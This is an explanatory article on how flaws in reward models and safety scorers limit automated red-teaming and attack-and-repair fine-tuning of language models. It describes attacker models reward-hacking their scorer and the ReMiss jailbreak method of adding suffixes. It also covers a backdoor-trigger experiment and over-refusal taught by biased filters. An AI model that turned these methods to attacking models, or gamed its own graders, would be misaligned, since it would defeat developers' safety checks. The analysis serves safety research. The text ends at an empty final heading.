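# Reward-model quality as a bottleneck for automated red-teaming and safety fine-tuning of language models

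## How attack-and-repair training works and what the scorer does in it

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Attacks on language models are mostly prompts, such as a request for dangerous instructions presented as fiction, or a question that draws insults out of a customer-service chatbot. Writing these prompts by hand is slow and somewhat expensive, so developers also use one language model (the attacker model) to write prompts that attack another (the target model). They then fine-tune the target, which means training it further on a small, chosen set of data, so that the prompts stop working. Repeating these steps creates an attack-and-repair loop.

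Each round of the loop produces tens of thousands of responses, too many for people to read, so an automatic grader, here called the scorer, judges which ones are harmful. Its judgments determine what the attacker learns to write and what the target learns to avoid, so the target also learns the scorer's mistakes.

The idea of training an attacker against an automatic grader dates from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022). Perez and colleagues had an attacker model write half a million opening questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot, then ran the chatbot's replies through a classifier trained to detect offensive text. The classifier flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%. When they trained the attacker with the classifier's output as its reward, the flagged share rose above 40%. But 78% of the questions now contained the word "invisible", because the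 attacker had converged on variants of asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. Perez and colleagues did not retrain the chatbot on what they found, but suggested training the two models jointly in future work.

### One round

In each round, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, usually several for each goal, such as extracting another customer's phone number. The target answers them. The scorer grades the answers, and the developers' software keeps those that fail, often after removing near-duplicates. The developers fine-tune the target on those failures and start again with the new version. They usually update the attacker as well, since prompts that worked on the old target should no longer work.

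*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's half of such a loop at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In each round, the attacker writes 12 attacks for each of 4 goals. The scorer gives every response a compliance score between 0 and 1, and a response below 0.25 counts as a break. The trainer compares each attack with the other 11 written for the same goal, makes the more successful ones more likely, and reloads the attacker. The reported runs last 50 rounds.

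To repair the target, developers mostly use one of two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply the answer the target should have given, such as a refusal with an offer of safer help, and adjust the model to make that answer more probable. In reinforcement learning, the target writes its own answers, the scorer gives each one a number (the reward), and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Developers don't have to write the right answer in advance, but what the target learns then depends on the reward.

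Reinforcement learning can carry a model a long way towards whatever happens to score well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual form:

$$r_{\text{total}} = r(x,y) - \lambda \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the model in training and π_ref a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The KL divergence measures how much the two models' probabilities differ, and it is zero when they agree exactly. A large λ keeps the model close to π_ref. Perez and colleagues used the same kind of penalty on their attacker, and the "invisible" questions came to dominate its output at the weakest setting they tried.

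### Reward models and the alternatives

A reward model is a language model converted to output a single number for a response. Developers train it on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt with the better one labeled. For example, in OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, people picked the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the reward model learned to predict their choice.

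The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 0.88. Training then minimises the pairwise loss

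$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

with r_c the score of the chosen response and r_r that of the rejected one. If the chosen response leads by 2 points the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by 2 the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is much larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

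Both formulas use only the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to each score changes nothing. The scale therefore has no built-in point at which answers become harmful, and one answer in a pair still ranks above the other even when both are dangerous. This matters in red-teaming, where the question is often whether an attack worked at all. Using a reward model to decide that requires choosing a cut-off and checking it against labelled examples.

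A safety classifier is better suited to that question. It learns from single texts labelled harmful or harmless and usually outputs a probability, which can be interpreted without a second response for comparison. Developers still have to pick a threshold, and the labels still limit what the classifier can detect. As Perez and colleagues point out, a classifier for hate speech will not detect misinformation.

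An LLM judge is a general language model that developers prompt with written criteria and the response to be graded. They can change the criteria by editing the prompt, without collecting new labels. However, Lambert reports that such judges have so far tended to score lower than dedicated reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

Some harms can be detected without a learned scorer. Perez and colleagues counted a reply as leaking training data if it shared 13 consecutive words with a training document, and found 1,709 such replies. A fixed rule like this takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it works poorly for most harms that lack a definite textual form. *Against The Achilles’ Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of red-teaming, mentions studies that decide whether an attack worked by looking for phrases such as "I am sorry". That test would count a reply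 that apologises and then complies as a refusal. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that keyword filters often make mistakes, though it adds that LLM judges also still err in both directions.

### What a wrong score does

The scorer can make two kinds of error: missed harm (a false negative), where it rates a harmful response as safe, and false success (a false positive), where it wrongly credits an attack with breaking the target. How much damage each error does depends on which of four jobs the scorer is doing: rewarding the attacker, filtering the training data, rewarding the target or measuring the result.

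When the scorer rewards the attacker, a false success trains the attacker to mislead the scorer. Suppose the target refuses all 12 attacks in one of the bank's groups, but the scorer mistakenly gives one refusal a compliance of 0.1 and the rest a 1. Liu and colleagues define the reward as one minus compliance, subtract the group's average, and divide by the group's standard deviation plus 0.1. The misscored attack gets about +2.4 and the other eleven about −0.2 each, so the update pushes the attacker towards whatever in that prompt misled the scorer. If this continues, the result is reward hacking, in which the score rises without the attacker doing what the score was meant to measure. Suppose instead that one attack works but the scorer misses it. All 12 rewards are equal, so the trainer drops the group as uninformative and the attacker learns nothing from the successful prompt.

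Finer grading can soften the effect of a scoring error, but many designs depend heavily on a single verdict of success. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an LLM judge applies a written rubric for each goal. The attacker can receive only three reward values, and the highest goes only to well-formatted attacks that succeed. If the judge wrongly marks a well-formatted attack as successful, its reward rises from near the bottom of the scale to the top.

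Filtering means choosing which examples go into the repair data. Harmful responses that the scorer misses are left out, so the target keeps the weakness. Worse, if developers also use the responses rated safe as model answers, the target learns to imitate the missed harm. The effect of a false success varies more. If the prompt was malicious and the target had already refused it, training on another refusal mostly wastes effort. If the prompt was innocent, the same training teaches the target to refuse legitimate requests, which is called over-refusal. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that will not explain how to kill a Python process, an ordinary programming task. A filter that overreacts to alarming words would regularly cause this problem.

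*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026), which studies datasets built by automatic detectors in finance, gives a reason to doubt that such errors are random and average out over a large dataset. The same rule produces both true and false detections, so the errors share the features the detector selects for. This also applies to a safety filter, so its false successes should cluster in particular subjects (medicine and computer security seem likely). The target would then learn a consistent wrong lesson about those subjects.

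The scorer can also reward the target directly through reinforcement learning, where even a slight bias in the scorer can skew the target's behaviour. OpenAI's labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the trained models' summaries drifted to the maximum length allowed. The equivalent in safety training would be a scorer that favours refusals slightly too often, or one that accepts dangerous content if its tone is polite. OpenAI also found that optimising too hard against the reward model made the summaries worse, an effect known as overoptimisation.

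The same scorer often serves two of these roles. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) uses a single evaluator's scores to reward both the attacker and the target. If that evaluator fails to recognize a kind of harm, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting it and the target gets no penalty for producing it, so neither model's training addresses it. *ARES* (2026) addresses such joint failures by repairing the reward model along with the target.

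The last step is measurement, usually by attack success rate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines this as the share of evaluated responses under attack that the evaluator classifies as violating. The benchmark also reports the rate for unmodified prompts, since some targets produce violating responses without any attack. Both rates depend on how the evaluator classifies responses, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) finds that reported attack success can depend more on the classifier or judge than on the attack.

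*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how large the distortion can get. It reports human labels for 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful. By the paper's counts, people rated 1,437 of them harmful and 5,205 harmless, so only about 22% of the flags were right. (The paper prints the two percentages the other way round, but it also reports fewer and fewer responses towards the harmful end of the rating scale, which fits the counts.) To correct for this, the paper multiplies the attack success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate, which tries many variants of a prompt, fell to the lowest. Because the labellers saw only flagged responses, the correction can remove false successes but cannot add back harm the judge missed.

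An attack success rate also does not measure over-refusal. A target that refuses every request gets the best possible score, zero. To detect over-refusal, developers need a separate test on harmless prompts, and its results also depend on a scorer.

### Why later rounds need a better scorer

Precision depends on how common real successes are, and a working repair loop makes them rarer. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) gives the relation:

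$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot Se}{\pi \cdot Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp)}$$

In this formula, π is the base rate, or the share of attacks that truly succeed. Se is the share of successful attacks that the scorer catches, and 1 − Sp is the false-positive rate, or the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags.

Suppose 2% of 10,000 attacks succeed, and the scorer catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It then flags 180 real successes and 490 false ones, so only 27% of its flags are right. On a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless responses, 95% of the same scorer's flags would be right. *SITO* (2026), a study of a commercial text-safety service, warns that precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to how many flags will be wrong when harm is rare.

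| Attacks that truly succeed | False-positive rate | Responses flagged | Real successes among them | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| 2% | 1% | 278 | 180 | 65% |
| 0.2% | 5% | 517 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 118 | 18 | 15% |

In the opening round, cutting the false-positive rate to 1% makes 180 of 278 flags correct. But if repair succeeds and true success falls to 0.2%, only 18 of 517 flags from the original 5% scorer are correct, and a developer who fine-tunes on them is training almost entirely on the scorer's mistakes. The developer would also see little sign of progress, because the measured attack success rate falls only from 6.7% to 5.2% when true success falls tenfold. To restore the 27% share of correct flags that the original scorer had in the opening round, the developer would need a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

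The 1% rows probably overstate the scorer's performance, because in practice reducing the false-positive rate also lowers recall, the share of real harm caught. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports a fine-tuned safety classifier that caught 40.0% of harmful text at a 1% false-positive rate, and only 13.8% when it reasoned before answering. At 40% recall, the scorer in the opening round would raise 178 flags, 80 of them for real successes, and miss another 120 successes. The classifier was not used in an attack loop, so the figures may not carry over exactly, but there is no reason to expect the trade-off to disappear.

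A better attacker has the opposite effect, raising the share of flags that are real. If 40% of attacks truly succeeded, 92% of the 5% scorer's flags would be real and its errors would hardly matter. The example also assumes that the scorer's error rates stay fixed, which is optimistic when an attacker trains against that same scorer and is rewarded for every false success. If repair outpaces attack, as developers intend, a scorer that was good enough for the first round may be too inaccurate for later ones, even though the scorer has not changed.

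## Gold-reward experiments: how reward-model error limits the trained model

To measure how much a flawed reward model harms the model trained on it, researchers need to know the true quality of every response, including the strange ones that appear only late in training. Paying people to grade that many responses is expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, treated the scores of a large reward model as the true quality. This "gold model" had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had built it for its early instruction-following models. The researchers used its scores to label pairs of responses, trained other reward models (the proxies) on those labels, optimised a language model against one proxy at a time, and graded the results with the gold model.

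The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, leaving the language model unchanged. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 responses to choose from, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which the proxy scored at 0.90 and the gold model at −0.34.

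### The effect of model size and data

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the same 90,000 comparisons, and the larger ones allowed a higher peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance, and optimising against them produced almost no improvement in the gold score. Beyond that point, all the proxies improved with more data, the larger ones generally faster. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times left the gold score unchanged, while training on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

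Using a larger language model and adding a KL penalty both helped less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model started with a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one but gained less from training, and both models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty to the reward, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

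### Where true reward peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and its starting point. The gold score R then closely follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(a - b\,d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(a - b\log d)$$

where a reflects the early gain and b how quickly the gain wears off. Each method has its own a and b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to n = 60,000.

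Setting the derivative to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, a − 2bd = 0, so

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R^* = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

(A caption in the paper gives a/2b as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, a − b log d − b = 0, so

$$d^* = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad R^* = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

In the reinforcement-learning runs, the same value of *a* fit proxies of all sizes, so larger proxies did better because they had a smaller *b*. The table below sets *a* to 1 and varies *b*. The values are invented for illustration, and they can be compared from row to row but not between the two methods.

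| b | Best-of-n: d at peak | Best-of-n: peak true reward | RL: d at peak | RL: peak true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 20.1 | 5.02 |
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 1.36 |

Doubling b from 0.25 to 0.5 halves the best true reward that best-of-n can reach and cuts the reinforcement-learning peak by 73%. The peak also comes sooner. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the best n drops from about 147 to about 6. If a developer trains with the worse reward model out to d = 20.1, the best stopping point for the better one, the formula gives a true reward of about −10, against 0 for the untrained model. I wouldn't trust the exact figure so far past the peak, but the same amount of training can clearly help with one reward model and do damage with another.

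One remedy is to retrain the reward model along the way. If developers split the distance d into k equal stages and refresh the reward model before each, the stages add up to

$$R(d) = d(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

In the bottom row of the table, four stages would add 0.5 × 2.7 × log 4, or about 1.9, to the peak of 1.36. This assumes that a and b stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The assumption looks doubtful in an attack-and-repair loop, where each round brings attacks the scorer has not seen.

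### How much more data can buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

If response quality follows a bell curve, the best of N random responses lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't support a better choice than the best of 2M. Once K exceeds log M, the model is moving further than its reward data can support.

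Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation and still held when they added noise to the labels. The result is somewhat discouraging for developers, because going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11%, if every comparison is equally relevant to every prompt.

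Methods that train the language model directly on preference pairs, such as direct preference optimisation, have the same problem even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of true reward.

A safety filter adds a second source of error. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) studies a system where a learned filter removes unsafe responses and a reward model picks among the rest. Harmful responses that the filter misses stay in the pool, and the reward model's errors determine whether one is selected. If 1 response in 100 is harmful and gets past the filter, the chance that the pool contains at least one such response is about 10% with 10 samples and 63% with 100.

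All of these gold-model experiments could understate the damage from reward-model error. The gold model and the proxy are both language models, and Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may make correlated mistakes. If both rate some kind of harmful answer too highly, training can produce more of it without lowering the gold score. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports such a shared blind spot among safety judges used as training rewards, and recommends audits that do not rely on the judges.

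### Does benchmark accuracy predict a good training signal?

A developer choosing a reward model usually has its benchmark score but doesn't know its b. RewardBench (Lambert and colleagues, 2024) measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is harder, and leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its 1,865 prompts cover six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most of them, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing gets 25% instead of 50%.

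Malik and colleagues then found that the benchmark scores predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-n sampling. They had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses on seven standard tests, none of which concerned safety, and the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results.

Reinforcement learning gave different results. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training.

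| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 built from the Tulu family, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| 3 deliberately poor ones from the same family | 6.1, 21.9, 42.0 | 38.0, 54.2, 56.4 |
| 2 from the same family, trained on other prompts | 65.6, 66.7 | 58.5, 57.0 |
| 3 built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4, 71.9, 72.9 | 56.4, 55.8, 54.5 |

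A very low score predicted a bad outcome, but above about 50, a higher score did not predict a better one. The best trained model came from a reward model that scored 55.6, and the three highest-scoring reward models produced some of the weakest results. Malik and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the reward model and the model being trained, and advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using that reward model directly.

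The table may make the middling reward models look better than they are. Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each run, which corresponds to the peak of the curve Gao and colleagues describe. A developer who can't reliably find that checkpoint could train past it, and would probably do so sooner with a less accurate reward model.

The safety part of the benchmark can't reveal the bias that leads to over-refusal. Each item has one response that declines the request and three that comply, and the refusal is always correct, so a reward model that simply preferred refusals would get a perfect score. There is also little room for improvement, since several leading models score above 95% on safety. On the original RewardBench, the repaired reward model in *ARES* averages 97.6%.

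### Accuracy and reward variance

Accuracy counts only which response ranks higher, not by how much. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show why the size of the difference matters. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the trained model's own responses to a prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

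If the responses that the model is likely to write all get nearly the same score, the model gets almost no training signal. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance of these scores to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time 10 times longer. They also prove, for a simplified model, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good response much higher than everything else.

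A safety scorer could easily have this problem. Suppose it scores one safe answer 0.98 and eleven harmful ones 0.97. The ranking is correct, but under the Commonwealth Bank team's formula from the previous section, the safe answer would get a push of only about +0.09, compared with +2.4 in the earlier example, where one response stood out clearly.

In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with each of five ordinary reward models, the gold reward itself, and a version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but moved the scores closer together. They put all seven on the same scale because multiplying scores by a constant changes their variance. The compressed gold reward had perfect accuracy but the lowest variance, 0.111, and it raised true reward much more slowly than the ordinary reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of the language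 model's own responses correctly. For the first couple of passes through the data, one ordinary reward model raised true reward more than the gold reward did.

Across the five ordinary reward models and the squeezed one, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the model's own responses and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy. Six models is a small sample, and the squeezed model, which the researchers built to make this point, accounts for some of the negative correlation. The advantage of high variance also faded with longer training, as true reward under the ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. In a second experiment with public reward models, the one with the highest variance was also inaccurate, and training on it raised its own score the most but did not produce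 the best true reward.

A reward model must be accurate to steer training in the right direction, and its scores must vary enough across responses for training to move at a useful speed. This variance also depends on the model being trained, which helps explain why no single ranking of reward models holds for every model. In repair loops, once a target refuses nearly every attack, its responses get similar scores and the variance shrinks, so learning slows unless the attacker finds prompts on which the target's answers still differ.

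*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tries to build a better benchmark from related theory. The benchmark penalizes a wrong ranking only as much as the error would harm training, since some errors are harmless and a few even help. This adjusted accuracy usually predicts the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy does, but it can still be a weak predictor.

### Tests on safety

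Most of these experiments concern general helpfulness, but *CleanRM* (2026) deals more directly with safety. It trains reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety preferences with imperfect labels, using different methods of correcting for the errors. It then uses each reward model to train the same two language models and measures their safety. With a reward model trained on the uncorrected labels, one of the two, Qwen3-8B, reached a safety score of 0.665 on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and 0.287 on another test, FFT. An existing correction method raised these scores to 0.705 and 0.401. CleanRM's own method, which adds a small number of clean labels, raised the FFT score to about 0.52, a 79.5% improvement over the uncorrected labels.

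This is fairly direct evidence that the reward model was the limit, because the researchers changed nothing else in the training. However, the gain varied a lot by test, with the existing method improving the FFT score by 40% and the HarmBench score by only 6%. Safety scores can also rise because the model refuses too much, so these results would be more convincing alongside a test on harmless requests.

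Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, studied reward models in another role, choosing training data. It was already known that fine-tuning a safe model on harmless data can make it less safe. Llama-3 gave unsafe answers to 37% of adversarial questions before fine-tuning and 96% after training on a set of medical questions and answers. The rate was 70% when another language model had first rewritten the medical answers as neatly structured lists. The same rewriting lowered the rate for a set of Python problems from 73% to 37%.

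Li and colleagues tested five reward models, which should have scored the rewritten answers higher if their scores reflected which data is safer to train on.

| Reward model | Original RewardBench score | Preferred the rewritten medical answer | Preferred the rewritten Python answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma | 94.3 | 40% | 19% |
| Skywork-Llama | 93.1 | 37% | 39% |
| QRM | 93.1 | 22% | 12% |
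| URM | 92.9 | 14% | 8% |
| InternLM2 | 87.6 | 92% | 97% |

Four of the five reward models usually gave the higher score to the version that did more damage to Llama-3. The exception had the lowest benchmark score. About half of the 4,000 top-scoring medical examples differed from one reward model to the next. Even so, the top 4,000 always left Llama-3 safer than the bottom 4,000, so the scores carried some information about safety.

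*Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* shows that a high reward-model score for an answer is not a reliable sign that training on it will keep a model safe. The paper's broader conclusion, that reward models cannot identify the answers people prefer, goes further than the evidence because no one asked people which version they liked better. The answers were harmless medical advice and code, and a reward model has no obvious reason to score a layout higher because of its side effects on a model's later behaviour. At least one rewritten answer also replaced the requested program with its output, so a lower score was sensible.

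### Jailbreaks as errors in an implied reward

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. Xie, Gao and colleagues argue in *Jailbreaking as a Reward Misspecification Problem* (2024) that jailbreaks exist because the reward used in that training ranks some harmful answers above harmless ones. If they are right, the quality of that reward would be the bottleneck for safety in general.

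Developers rarely publish their reward models, so Xie and colleagues infer the reward from the target's behaviour. The starting point is the training objective from the previous section, reward minus λ times the KL divergence from a reference model. The model that maximises it is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives λ log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so the implied reward of an answer is, up to scale, the logarithm of how much more likely training has made it. ReGap is the difference in implied reward between a harmless answer y⁺ and a harmful one y⁻:

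$$\text{ReGap}(x, y^+, y^-) = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

A negative ReGap means that training has favoured the harmful answer on that prompt. Xie and colleagues built ReMiss, an attacker that adds a suffix to a harmful request. It searches for suffixes that lower ReGap while still reading like ordinary text.

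With ten tries per request, ReMiss broke Vicuna-13b, an open chat model, on 94% of test requests. AdvPrompter, a similar attacker that tries to make one particular harmful answer more likely, succeeded on 68%. ReGap was also better at separating successful attacks on Vicuna-13b from failed ones. Given a random successful attack and a random failed one, it ranked them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 82% for the kind of measure AdvPrompter uses. Xie and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the response contained no stock refusal phrase, which is an unreliable test, but ReMiss kept its lead when they used language models as judges.

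The evidence that ReGap explains jailbreaks is weaker. In one test, Xie and colleagues used five models with a planted backdoor, a secret suffix that makes the model comply with anything. ReGap was negative on about 20% of prompts with no suffix, 40% with the wrong suffix and 99% with the right one. But they had generated the harmful answers by running the same model with the right suffix, so those answers were bound to be likely when the suffix was present, which nearly guaranteed the 99% result. The 20% result means that ReGap often gives false alarms when nothing has triggered the backdoor.

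The theory has more trouble explaining the results for Llama2-7b-chat. ReGap stayed positive on every attacked prompt, yet ReMiss still jailbroke the model on about 11 of the 104 test requests. The phrase-matching test may have counted some failed attacks as successes. But real jailbreaks can also occur with a positive ReGap, because it measures how much training changed the model's probabilities, not the final probabilities themselves. Suppose the reference model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.5 and a refusal 0.01, and training changes these to 0.3 and 0.1. ReGap is then +2.8, although the harmful answer is still three times as likely as the refusal. In such a case, the reward ranked the answers correctly, but training did not change the probabilities enough to make the refusal more likely than the harmful answer.

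The choice of reference model raises another doubt. The derivation requires π_ref to be the target as it was before safety training, so a gap measured against an unrelated model is not the reward implied by the target's own training. Xie and colleagues used Llama2-7b as the reference for every target, even Mistral-7b-instruct, which does not descend from it, and ReMiss jailbroke that model on every test request within ten tries. When they replaced the reference with the much smaller TinyLlama in attacks on Llama2-7b-chat, the success rate over ten tries did not change, although no attack worked on the first try. With no reference model, the success rate over ten tries fell to zero. A reference model is evidently useful to the attacker, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it keeps the search from going too far in suppressing refusals.

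Even with the right reference, a negative ReGap is not necessarily caused by errors in the original reward model. The target's training may never have included that kind of prompt, in which case even a perfect reward model could not have corrected the target's response to it. More varied attacks would then help more than a better reward model.

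## MART: scorers that choose the training data

In *MART* (Multi-round Automatic Red-Teaming), Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of the complete attack-and-repair loop at Meta. The target was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model with almost no safety training. MART uses scorers to select training data for both the attacker and the target, not to reward either model directly.

### How each model gets its data

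Ge and colleagues started the attacker and the target from the same LLaMA model, which they had fine-tuned on about 3,850 ordinary instructions and answers. They also collected about 2,400 malicious prompts without answers and kept 752 for testing. Each prompt had a harm category, such as illegal activities, and an attack style.

Ge and colleagues first trained the attacker to write a new prompt in the same category and style as a seed prompt. In each round, the attacker then received prompts that had worked in the previous round and wrote similar ones. If a new prompt also worked, the researchers trained the attacker to produce it when given the old one.

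Ge and colleagues fine-tuned the target on the best of its own answers to the new prompts, so nobody had to write example answers by hand. In most rounds the target gave only one answer per prompt, so it learned from attacks it had already handled well, and prompts that drew a bad answer never entered its training data. Those prompts went to the attacker, which wrote variations on them for the next round.

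Ge and colleagues needed more good answers than this produced in the first and last rounds. In the first round, they also put a safety instruction before each prompt, then removed the instruction when training the target on the safer answers. In the last round, they sampled several answers per prompt and picked at random among those that passed.

### Selecting by two scores

One reward model gives each answer a safety score s between 0 and 1, and another gives it a helpfulness score h. Three cut-offs then decide what happens:

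$$s < \theta_{\text{adv}} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the prompt joins the attacker's data}$$

$$s > \theta_{s} \ \text{and}\ h > \theta_{h} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the answer joins the target's data}$$

MART discards answers that meet neither condition. The helpfulness cut-off guards against over-refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for a tweet saying that a named person takes hard drugs because everyone in San Francisco does. The target's blunt refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so MART did not train the target on it.

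Another prompt asked what people who want to skip taxes would ask their accountant. The target said that skipping taxes is illegal and listed questions about legal savings. This answer scored 0.91 and 0.85. The table below shows how selection would treat the same prompt with different answers and scores. Only the first row is real. The target's cut-offs are 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness, which worked best in the paper's tests. The attacker's cut-off is assumed to be 0.5.

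| Target's answer to the tax question | Safety | Helpfulness | Added to the attacker's data | Added to the target's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists legal savings | 0.91 | 0.85 | Nothing | The good answer |
| Explains how to hide income | 0.10 | 0.80 | The prompt | Nothing |
| Explains how to hide income, but the scorer misses the harm | 0.85 | 0.80 | Nothing | The harmful answer |
| Lists legal savings, but the scorer rates it unsafe | 0.30 | 0.85 | The prompt | Nothing |

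The harmful answer that the scorer missed in the third row trains the target to give advice on tax evasion. The error also keeps the prompt out of the attacker's training data, so the next round will probably contain fewer attacks that would expose the problem. The gap between the cut-offs gives some protection. If the scorer had rated the harmful answer at 0.6, neither model would have been trained on the example.

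In the last row, the target loses a good example and the attacker learns to write other harmless tax questions. If the scorer tends to rate any answer about tax as unsafe, it will reject good answers to those questions too. MART never trains the target against a rejected answer, so the error doesn't directly teach it to refuse. But the tax answers that pass may be unusually cautious, and only the helpfulness cut-off keeps out outright refusals.

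### What the scorers had learned

Ge and colleagues took both reward models from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its next family of models. Meta's annotators wrote prompts and chose the better of two answers, following separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety. Meta trained two reward models because helpfulness and safety can conflict, and a single model would have to identify adversarial prompts before ranking the answers. Meta trained the safety model on its own safety comparisons and similar data from Anthropic. It also added 10% helpfulness data, which made the model more accurate when both answers were safe.

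Only 18% of Meta's safety comparisons paired a safe answer with an unsafe one. Both answers were safe in 47% and both were unsafe in 35%, so most of the comparisons gave little information about what separates safe answers from unsafe ones.

On new safety comparisons, the safety model agreed with the annotators 64.5% of the time. Agreement was 94.3% when the annotators considered one answer significantly better and 55.3% when they saw almost no difference. The helpfulness model agreed with them on 62.8% of the same comparisons, so specialising gained only a little. With a cut-off of 0.15, 89% of the answers that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. A cut-off of 0.8 would catch more but also raise more false alarms.

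*Llama 2* also warns that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy as the chat model's answers change, so Meta collected new comparisons every week to keep its reward models accurate. Ge and colleagues used the finished reward models throughout to score a different model's answers to prompts that changed every round.

### Results and human checks

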